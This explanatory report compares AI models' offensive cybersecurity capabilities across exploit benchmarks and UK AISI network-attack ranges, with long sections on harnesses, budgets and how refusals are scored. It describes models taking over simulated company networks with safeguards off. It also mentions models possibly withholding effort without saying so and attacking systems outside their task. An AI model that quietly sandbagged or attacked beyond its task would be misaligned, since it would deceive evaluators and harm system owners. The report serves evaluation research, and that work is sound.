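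Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 under slightly different conditions from those for the other models. Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical, but Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Only one judge, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, assessed Anthropic's runs, while the other runs had two. When people checked a sample of verdicts, they found 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw, 2 of which this judge had wrongly accepted. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the models' ranking. The effect of the additional instructions is harder to estimate.

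With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of 185 flaws (9%) in the V8 engine in ExploitGym, but 18 of 41 (44%) in ExploitBench. ExploitBench allowed three runs per bug and supplied the patch. Its bugs came from a public tracker of V8 exploits, whereas ExploitGym includes many crashes found by fuzzing, some of which may not be exploitable.

### Later ExploitGym scores

OpenAI's scores for its newer models are much higher, at 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. The academic results are 17.5% for Mythos Preview and 13.4% for GPT-5.5. The two sets are comparable only if OpenAI used the same 898 tasks, time limit, defence settings and scoring rule. The scoring rule alone could make a large difference, since GPT-5.5 would rise from 13.4% to 23.4% if every captured flag counted.

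The GPT-6 Cyber figure can't come from a single pass over all 898 tasks, because solving 435 would give 48.4% and solving 436 would give 48.6%. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks. The other two scores match whole numbers of tasks, 272 and 381, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI used the full set.

The size of the jump is another reason to treat the scores with care. GPT-5.6 Sol's score would mean that it exploited 272 of the flaws by itself, while all the agents in the academic study together exploited 239, even counting extra runs of up to six hours. The increase may be real progress, but a longer time limit or a looser scoring rule would have the same effect. The scores are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's models have improved, but they don't show that GPT-6 Astra is more than twice as good as Mythos Preview.

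### FrontierCyber: real products with no planted flaw

In both of those benchmarks, the agent knows which flaw to exploit. FrontierCyber removes that help. Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, gives the agent a real, current product and a goal that it can verify, such as running a command on a server. Nobody has planted a flaw, so the agent may have to find a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on 226 of these challenges:

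| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the Easy challenges than on the other two levels. The difficulty labels are predictions, and they weren't very accurate, at least for these models. The overall increase from 34 to 86 is more informative than the results for any one level.

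Astra found and exploited several unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed. One gave it control of the server process in a widely used database system, including the latest release at the time. Another let it run code in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, however, so in normal use an attacker would need a second flaw to take over the browser. Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Irregular ran the evaluation with OpenAI and published no results for other developers' models.

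### The UK institute's narrow tasks and The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute tests individual skills before it tests whole attacks. It has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives these average pass rates at the expert level:

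| Model | Expert tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Several news reports put GPT-5.5 ahead of Mythos Preview based on these figures, but the institute considered the difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The gap between those two models and the other two is much larger.

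A model that can do each step of an attack may still fail to complete the whole attack. It has to remember what it has learned about the network, choose where to go next and recover when a step fails. The institute built cyber ranges to test this. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first access to full takeover. According to gentic.news, the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

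In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to CyberScoop, earlier models had never averaged more than 16 of the 32 steps. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 attempts. In a later test, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which also reports three successes for GPT-5.5 instead of two.

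Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models reliably. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, the newer one would still lead by a gap as large as six successes to three nearly one time in five. The institute's relevant result for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a harder range, so it isn't directly comparable.

The institute's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the industrial equipment, so the failure does not measure its skill with the equipment itself. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did not finish it.

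### Zero Energy

Both Astra models have since beaten a much harder range, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a company network with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberate way in. The institute built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

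| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. The success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed much less time and money. Many headlines used its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost. Some also compared those five hours with the five months the institute spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

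GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that Zero Energy was hard for a strong model from July, though the institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The institute also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before.

A set-up error made the test easier than the institute intended by giving the models access to too many internal systems at the start, although they still had no login details. They therefore started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the company. This makes the result strong evidence that the Astra models can move through a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

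The test differed from a real attack in several other ways. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models had no internet access, which probably made their work harder. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model.

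### What a range without defenders can't show

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch the network and respond. The institute's earlier ranges also lacked active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. In a real company, an analyst who noticed the intrusion could disconnect a machine or reset a password, which might force the attacker to start again. The median solve took 15.4 hours, which would give a security team a long time to notice.

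Defenders might still have failed to stop GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had little reason to avoid detection when nobody was monitoring the network, and it might have acted more carefully if detection had consequences. A range without defenders can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access once people began looking for it, or do serious damage before they removed it.

Skill at avoiding detection may not improve at the same rate as other attack skills. Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 22 smaller tasks across three areas. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. The evidence is limited because there were so few tasks, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that succeeds on an undefended range will also succeed on a defended one.

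Evaluators could measure detection without a human team by recording which of an agent's actions set off an alarm. The consultancy Booz Allen does something similar in its Cyber Weapon Index, which it scores from network traffic, machine logs and an intrusion-detection system. For each range, evaluators could then report how often a model succeeded, how many alerts it caused and how early the first one came. Two models that succeed in every run might still differ greatly in the number and timing of their alerts.

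### Which developers are missing

These tests cover the developers very unevenly.

| Test | Developers with reported scores | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original study | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | xAI |
| ExploitGym, original study | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | xAI |
| UK expert tasks, scores above | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, xAI |
| The Last Ones, completion rates above | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, xAI |
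| Zero Energy | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, xAI |
| FrontierCyber, Astra evaluation | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, xAI |

ExploitBench and ExploitGym have the widest coverage, but both original studies predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Zero Energy and FrontierCyber include GPT-6 Astra but no competitor's models. The two Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy, but this doesn't show that they are better at attacking networks than Anthropic's or Google's models, because the institute has not yet tested other developers' models on it, though it expects to.

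## Keeping the harness and the budget equal

Two models in the same table may have had different tools, time limits or reasoning settings. An evaluator has to decide which of these to hold equal, and the decision can change which model ranks first.

### One neutral harness or each developer's own

In a neutral harness, every model gets the same prompts, tools and limits, so a difference in scores reflects the models, at least in that harness. Evaluators can instead run each model in its native harness, the developer's own tool, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. This measures the products that customers use, but it can't show whether the model or the tool caused a difference in scores.

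A plain neutral harness favours models that manage well without help, and it can handicap a model whose developer trained it to use a particular tool. Native harnesses favour developers that have put more work into their tools, and they bring product decisions into the test. For example, the instructions for Claude Code's built-in security review exclude or restrict some classes of flaw. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which covers a benchmark from the security vendor Snyk, reports that the built-in review found 83 of 105 known vulnerabilities. With a different prompt, the count rose to 93 and the cost fell by 37%. This was a single run, but a reader who saw only the first result might have blamed the model for vulnerabilities missed because of the prompt.

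Running a model in its developer's own harness doesn't reliably raise its score. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that, on METR's own tasks, neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did better than the simpler harnesses METR normally uses.

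### ExploitBench's three arms

ExploitBench, the test of exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, measured this effect directly by adding two arms to the main one, which used the same plain runner for every model. The second arm coached models with three automatic messages. If a model went 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, the runner prompted it to submit what it had. When it had used 75% of its turns, the runner prompted it to concentrate on the best result still within reach. If it stopped early, the runner prompted it to continue.

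The table shows on how many of the 41 bugs each model succeeded, first without coaching and then with it.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | $204 → $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | $51 → $67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | $30 → $46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | $28 → $20 |
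| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | $35 → $53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | $5.41 → $7.23 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | $6.49 → $7.27 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 → 5 | 0 → 0 | $0.77 → $1.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | $0.81 → $2.75 |

The same three coaching messages helped GPT-5.5 a lot, but Gemini fell sharply when it received them, from second place to fifth on control inside the sandbox. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because connection failures that ended Gemini's runs early also roughly tripled. With coaching, Mythos Preview gained access to memory outside the sandbox on more bugs (27 instead of 21) but ran its own code on fewer (16 instead of 18).

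In the third arm, Lee and Brumley replaced the runner with the developer's command-line tool. They tested only GPT-5.5, in Codex, so this arm doesn't compare the developers' tools with each other. GPT-5.5 triggered 31 bugs and gained control inside the sandbox on 20. That is close to the coached result, but each run cost $10 instead of $67, partly because Codex ended runs sooner. GPT-5.5's only success at running its own code also came in this arm, compared with 18 successes for Mythos Preview in the plain runner.

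### How much a harness can add

The security company depthfirst recorded how its success rate on CyberGym, where an agent has to reproduce a known flaw, rose as it improved its agent:

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| GPT-5 instead of Sonnet 4.5 | 30% |
| An explanation of how the test runs each proof of concept | almost 38% |
| Tools to add debugging messages and recompile the program | 41% |
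| A separate agent to do that first | 48% |
| Helper agents for small jobs | 51% |
| Final system, on a larger set of tasks | 53% |

The explanation was the easiest change to make and one of the most useful. Without it, the agent would submit a plausible input, get no crash, conclude that the test was broken and stop.

All but the last figure come from 50 development tasks, where each task counts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The last figure comes from about 1,320 tasks, but depthfirst doesn't report the basic agent's score on those. It also says it built the system specifically for CyberGym, which makes the 53% hard to compare with results from general-purpose agents. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, so a new model scored nearly as high as depthfirst's specially engineered system.

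The choice among ready-made harnesses made much less difference on the same benchmark. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four of them at about $2 per task, success rates ranged only from 7.2% to 9.4%. But the four solved largely different tasks, and together they solved 18.4% of the tasks.

The security company Hacktron reported a much larger effect in 2026. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini) describes a search for 15 recently patched bugs in one web application. Hacktron's system directs a model through one type of vulnerability after another and then has it validate its findings. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in this system and 49% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46% in Hacktron's system and 43% in Claude Code.

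These percentages give more weight to severe bugs. GPT-5.5 found 11 of the 15 bugs when it ran in Hacktron's system and 7 when it ran in Codex. The published scores fit a scheme that gives five points for a critical bug, three for a high-severity bug and one for a medium-severity bug, for a total of 35. Under that scheme, the two extra critical bugs GPT-5.5 found in Hacktron's system account for 29 of the 40 percentage points between its two results. Hacktron sells the winning harness, is working with OpenAI to find flaws in OpenAI's systems, and reports only one result per set-up. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 6 percentage points when each ran in its developer's own tool and by 43 when both ran in Hacktron's.

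Such a gap can be partly noise, even without a specialised security harness. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) gave GPT-5 the same 104 web exploitation tasks in three general coding tools. Codex solved 70 in each of two passes, OpenCode solved 57 and then 54, and Pi solved 58 and then 46. Codex was probably better, but Pi's own results differed by 12 tasks, which was also its gap to Codex in the first pass.

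### Does the order of models change?

To answer this, an evaluator has to run several models in several harnesses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, did so on three sets of computer tasks, none of them specifically about security. On one set of 63 difficult command-line tasks, the two leading models solved:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
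| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| Developer's own tool | 31 | 35 |

Claude leads in OpenHands and GPT leads everywhere else. Claude's lead of five tasks could be chance, since only one run per task counts. Its drop from 36 tasks in OpenHands to 19 in PI is much less likely to be chance. One likely cause is that PI doesn't stop a command that hangs, so a single stuck command can use up the rest of the run. GPT usually avoided this by setting its own time limits on commands.

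The developers' own harnesses had mixed results here too. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three task sets, but Codex was never the best for GPT.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found smaller effects when they ran seven models in three harnesses on software repair tasks and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and the small Qwen3.6 model last in all three harnesses, but the order of the models between them changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 tasks in both of its OpenCode runs, while HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell behind HY4-Preview in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness.

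The type of task also affects how much a model ranking changes between harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models match across harnesses. Its estimates of agreement range from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research, though the 0.15 estimate is very uncertain. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports ranking reversals within a single benchmark.

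The closest evidence for vulnerability search comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde, who tried four models with different instructions on the same production codebase. These are the average numbers of confirmed security flaws per run:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 |

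GPT-5.5 came first with the minimal prompt, and Composer-2.5, a cheaper model from the coding-tool company Cursor, came first with the detailed one. This change in order is uncertain because each set-up had only two runs, and one model's count could shift by a third between runs. GPT-5.5 still found more flaws rated critical or high, 54 against 40.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested the detailed prompt with a map of how the program's functions call each other. Compared with the minimal prompt, this raised a severity-weighted score by 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. A careful harness may therefore narrow the gap between weak and strong models. But Hacktron's system widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so readers can't correct for the harness with a general rule.

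Large differences between models usually persist when the harness changes, but small ones often don't. Someone who wants to compare the models themselves should use at least two harnesses and run each model at least twice in each. If switching harnesses changes a result no more than repeating the run does, the harness probably didn't cause the change. A buyer who has already chosen a tool can test the models in that tool alone.

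### Turns, tokens, time or money

An agent can go on working for as long as someone pays for it, so every test needs a limit. Each common limit penalises a different kind of model:

| Limit | Penalises | Suits the question |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Models that take many small steps | How far can a model get in a given number of actions? |
| Tokens | Models that reason at length, and harnesses that send a lot of text | How much can it do with a given amount of text? |
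| Time | Slow models and busy providers | Can it finish before a deadline? |
| Money | Models with high prices | What can a team get for its budget? |

ExploitBench allows 300 turns, each a round of reasoning followed by an action. Lee and Brumley argue that a turn is the same unit of effort for every model. In their view, a spending limit also measures a provider's prices, and a time limit measures how busy its servers are that day. They point to ExploitGym, where some models completed roughly eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. In their own test, Claude Haiku 4.5 took about three minutes on average to reach the patched code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took almost four hours.

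Turns also differ in size, which counts against using them as the limit. In ExploitBench, the amount of text per turn varied about threefold between models. The prompt also encouraged models to send several independent commands at once, so a model that did this well could get more done in a turn. Lee and Brumley report that the number of turns models needed to reach the same stage was within about a factor of two. That holds for control inside the sandbox, but to reach the patched code, Haiku averaged 32 turns and Gemini 144, a factor of 4.5. Time differed far more, by over eightyfold, so turns were the fairer limit in this test. Limiting turns didn't make spending equal, though, since a Mythos Preview run cost four times as much as a GPT-5.5 run.

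Token limits are hard to make equal because developers divide text into tokens differently. Most of the tokens an agent uses are usually input, because the harness resends the conversation so far to the model at every turn. Providers charge less for repeated text they have stored, or cached, so an evaluator has to say whether cached input counts towards the limit. Caching also affects spending limits. Lee and Brumley halved their costs, with no change in scores, by connecting directly to the developers instead of through an intermediary that didn't cache the text.

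Tools with the same budget may not spend the same amount. Dhakal and colleagues allowed all three tools 75 cents per task, but Codex spent an average of 27 cents and the other two about 12. Some of Codex's advantage may have come from the extra spending.

Harnesses may also have built-in limits. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran one model in five harnesses on 33 capture-the-flag tasks, with the same time limits. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15, although Claude Code cost three times as much. CAI, a security harness from the team's own company, solved 7. But CAI stops after 100 turns, so the shared time limits didn't give it the same budget.

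### Reasoning effort

A turn limit doesn't control how much a model reasons before each action, and the effort setting can matter more than the difference between developers. Wang and colleagues compared low and high settings on 300 CyberGym tasks, with at most 100 turns per task:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 19.3% |
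| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 4.7% |

GPT-5 scored well below both Claude models at the low setting and above both at the high setting. Depending on the setting used, a table would have shown either Anthropic ahead by ten points or OpenAI ahead by almost three.

Setting every model to "high" doesn't ensure equal reasoning budgets, because each developer defines that setting for its own models. Li and colleagues add that the same label may not even give one model the same reasoning budget in two different harnesses. An evaluator can instead run each model at several settings and compare results that cost about the same. To measure how capable the models can be, it is reasonable to run them all at their highest setting, provided the report also states how much each model cost to run.

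### A score as a curve

A single score measures performance at one budget, and a different model can win at another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore plots progress against tokens used. A graph in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, each model had completed at every point up to 100 million tokens. Most lines are averages of ten runs, with shading from the best run to the worst.

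The open-weight GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It then kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. With a small enough budget, GLM-5.2 would have looked at least as good as Opus, and only the rest of the curve shows that Opus could go further. If a curve is still rising at the token limit, the final score understates what the model could do with more tokens. If it has been flat for a long time, a larger budget probably wouldn't help much.

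On the ExploitBench bugs where Mythos Preview managed to run its own code, it usually did so between turns 110 and 200. A limit of 100 turns would have removed most of those successes and made the model look much closer to its competitors.

The choice of horizontal axis still affects which models look better. At the developers' list prices, 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the graph showed dollars instead of tokens, DeepSeek's curve would shift far to the left.

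An evaluator can plot a curve without a separate run for each budget by setting one generous limit, recording when each success occurs and counting how many came within each smaller budget. The result is only approximate if the harness tells the model how much of its budget remains, because the model may work differently when it is running low. AISI repeated the comparison on its shorter tasks with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

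### What a report must state

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a benchmark report should identify the harness configuration as well as the model. It notes that the harness can affect both scores and safety. In preliminary OpenAI experiments, models' tendency to attack systems outside the task was lower in a production harness than in a research one, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

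Someone checking a comparison needs the following details for every model in it:

- **Model:** the exact version, the date of the test, the provider that served it, the reasoning effort and the maximum length of a reply.
- **Harness:** its name and version, every change from the default, and whether all models used the same one.
- **Prompts:** the full text, including any coaching sent during a run.
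- **Starting information:** whether the agent received a description of the flaw, a patch, file names or other hints.
- **Tools and access:** what the agent could run, whether it could reach the internet, and how long a single command could take.
- **Memory:** what the harness does when the conversation becomes too long, since it may shorten the history or end the run.
- **Limits:** the maximum turns, tokens, time and money, including the harness's built-in limits, and how many runs reached each one. A token limit should say whether cached input counts.
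- **Attempts:** the number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average, the best run or everything solved in any run.
- **Failed runs:** how the evaluator scored refusals, crashes and lost connections, and which runs it repeated.
- **Tuning:** which tasks and models the evaluator used while developing the harness and prompts.
- **Actual use:** the turns, tokens, time and money that each model used, with the prices and their date.
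- **Records:** the result of every task and, where safe to publish, the transcripts.

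## Handling refusals and restricted models

A model can score low on a security test because it failed the tasks or because something stopped it from trying them. In ExploitGym, where an agent has to turn a known crash into control of a program, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of 898 flaws with OpenAI's safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned the default filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt. A reader who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 can't write exploits.

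### How each kind of refusal shows in the logs

A model may decline a task itself, or the provider may step in. The evidence left behind depends on which of these happened:

| What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The model refused | A normal reply that declines in words, sometimes after several steps of work |
| The provider's filter blocked the request | An error or block notice instead of a reply, often before the agent has run anything |
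| The provider passed the request to a weaker model | A normal reply, perhaps with a different model name or price attached |
| The provider's terms forbid the test | No log, because nobody ran the test, or a log that stops when the provider closes the account |

The access programmes that Wang and colleagues used removed the filters but not the caution that models learn in training. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 declined 23. An evaluator can find such refusals by searching the transcripts if the model cites safety as its reason. Early stopping is harder to classify because the transcript may not show whether the model was mistaken or reluctant. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, used an average of 14 of the 120 minutes allowed for each task, often because it judged the flaw impossible to exploit.

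Filters usually stop a run early. With OpenAI's filters on, 88.2% of GPT-5.5's runs ended before the model had used any tools. The remaining runs averaged 4.4 requests to the model and never got past exploring the target. A harness that treats every error as a lost connection will record these blocks as technical faults, so the evaluator should keep the text of each error.

Removing the filters makes little difference if the model itself declines. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests, such as those about bypassing a login, that each model completed in an internal test. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and Sol without the filters completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI built this test to measure refusals, so it doesn't show whether the answers worked.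 On ExploitBench, with the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol without the filters did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, despite refusing nearly every request in the internal test.

A switch to a weaker model is the easiest case to miss. *How Good Is GPT-6 Astra For Cybersecurity?* (Veiseh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards rerouted security queries sent to Claude Fable 5. If the provider doesn't announce the switch, the evaluator gets a plausible answer and attributes it to the wrong model. Recording the model name returned with every reply will catch this if the provider reports the name accurately. Otherwise, a sudden change in speed or price may be the only clue.

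Refusals can also become more frequent during a test. Veiseh writes that the public GPT-6 Astra gets stricter with users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of attack tasks from one account may be flagged this way, and the model would then refuse later tasks more often than earlier ones. If the tasks are in random order, comparing the refusal rates in the first and last quarters of the run would show whether this happened.

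### BB Arena

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (version of 25 November 2026) shows how much refusals can affect a ranking. The benchmark has 100 private labs, which are small websites and APIs with vulnerabilities taken from the organisers' own security research. The agent gets no source code or hints. Each lab has four stages, from the first break-in to the end of a chain of attacks, and the agent must prove all four to solve the lab. A stage counts only if the lab's checker detected the action and the agent's log contains the exact proof for that copy of the lab. The final result includes a retry.

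BB Arena tested 31 configurations, each a model at one effort level, in the same neutral harness. It ranked 20 of them. These are eight of the rows:

| Model and effort | Labs solved | Stages proved (of 400) | Logged refusals | Time per lab | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high | 22 | 178 | 0 | 24.3 min | $923 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 21 | 175 | 0 | 23.6 min | $399 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, max | 21 | 168 | 0 | 24.7 min | $33 |
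| Grok 4.7, high | 18 | 152 | 0 | 16.6 min | $748 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, max | 12 | 132 | 0 | 24.6 min | $178 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12 | 129 | 1 | 10.3 min | $194 |
| GPT-6 Sol, high | 5 | 88 | 0 | 5.9 min | $45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 0 | 18 | 0 | 2.5 min | $3 |

Opus 5 leads by one lab, which is too small a margin to distinguish it from the next two models. DeepSeek solved almost as many labs for less than a twentieth of the cost, and it solved the most on the first attempt, with 17.

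The other 11 configurations have no rank because safety refusals stopped them in more than 10 labs. No Google model is among the 20 ranked, nor is GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any version of Claude Fable. Readers can't tell from the ranking alone whether a missing model refused too often or BB Arena never ran it, and they might wrongly assume that it did worse than the lowest-ranked models. A configuration that refused in 11 labs could have solved many of the other 89. Opus 5 therefore leads only among configurations that refused in 10 or fewer labs, and that group excludes several of the strongest models on other tests. BB Arena lists the refusals separately, and anyone who uses the ranking should read that list too.

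GPT-6 Sol solved 5 labs on BB Arena, compared with 12 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored slightly higher on CyberBench, so the lab results alone don't show a decline in ability. BB Arena logged no refusals for GPT-6 Sol, but the model spent only 5.9 minutes on each lab, about a quarter of the time that the top three used. Claude Haiku 5.5 stopped even sooner and solved no labs, although it scored 75.5% on CyberBench. The two benchmarks test different skills, so both models may simply be poor at attacking websites whose code they can't see. They may also have held back without saying so. A refusal count of zero doesn't rule that out, and only the transcripts could show which explanation is right.

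BB Arena's chart marks configurations with verified cyber access, for which the provider had loosened its restrictions. Scores for these configurations don't apply to a customer with an ordinary account that lacks such access.

### Four rules and two different winners

Suppose two models are each given the same 100 tasks. Model A refuses 40 of them and solves 42 of the other 60. Model B refuses none. It solves 36 of the 60 tasks that A accepted and 12 of the 40 that A refused, for a total of 48.

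| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | 42 of 100 (42%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | B |
| Exclude the refused tasks for both models | 42 of 60 (70%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | A |
| Exclude any model with more than 10 refusals | Not ranked | 48 of 100 (48%) | B, alone |
| Report refusals separately | 42 solved, 18 failed, 40 refused | 48 solved, 52 failed | Depends on the question |

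Counting refusals as failures is right for someone who will use the models exactly as tested, because a refused task still hasn't been done. Vals AI counts refusals this way on CyberBench.

Excluding refused tasks gives a fairer comparison of skill on the remaining tasks, provided the evaluator excludes them for every model. If A's refusals were removed only from A's total, the scores would be 70% for A and 48% for B, and A would benefit from having skipped tasks that B found hard. The remaining tasks may not represent the whole test, since models are more likely to refuse the most attack-oriented ones. When many models each refuse different tasks, few tasks may be left.

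Excluding models that refuse too often, as BB Arena does, avoids misleadingly low scores but can leave the strongest models out of the ranking. It also requires a cut-off for the number of refusals, and a model with 10 refusals may not differ much from one with 11. The exact cut-off mattered little for the models BB Arena kept, since 19 of the 20 ranked configurations had no logged refusals and the other had one.

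Reporting refusals separately keeps all the information and lets readers apply their own rule for counting them. Readers can also work out the range of possible scores. If A had attempted everything, it would have solved between 42 and 82 tasks, and it would have overtaken B by solving 7 of the 40 it refused. Artificial Analysis (2026) charts successes and safety blocks separately in its Cyber Index. The index covers finding, reproducing and patching flaws, but not building working exploits. This should reduce refusals, but it also means that the index can't show which model is best at exploitation.

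Whichever rule the evaluator chooses, the scoring code needs checking, because it may reward a refusal, as Cisco's did on patched repositories.

### Access for vetted users

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer cyber restrictions. The programmes admit different users and remove different restrictions, so "tested with trusted access" doesn't fully describe a test.

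OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level filters, for work like code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vulnerability research, exploit validation and authorised security testing. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and restricts them to approved purposes. Shao reported that only some Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber at first, so approval for Red doesn't guarantee access to the newest model.

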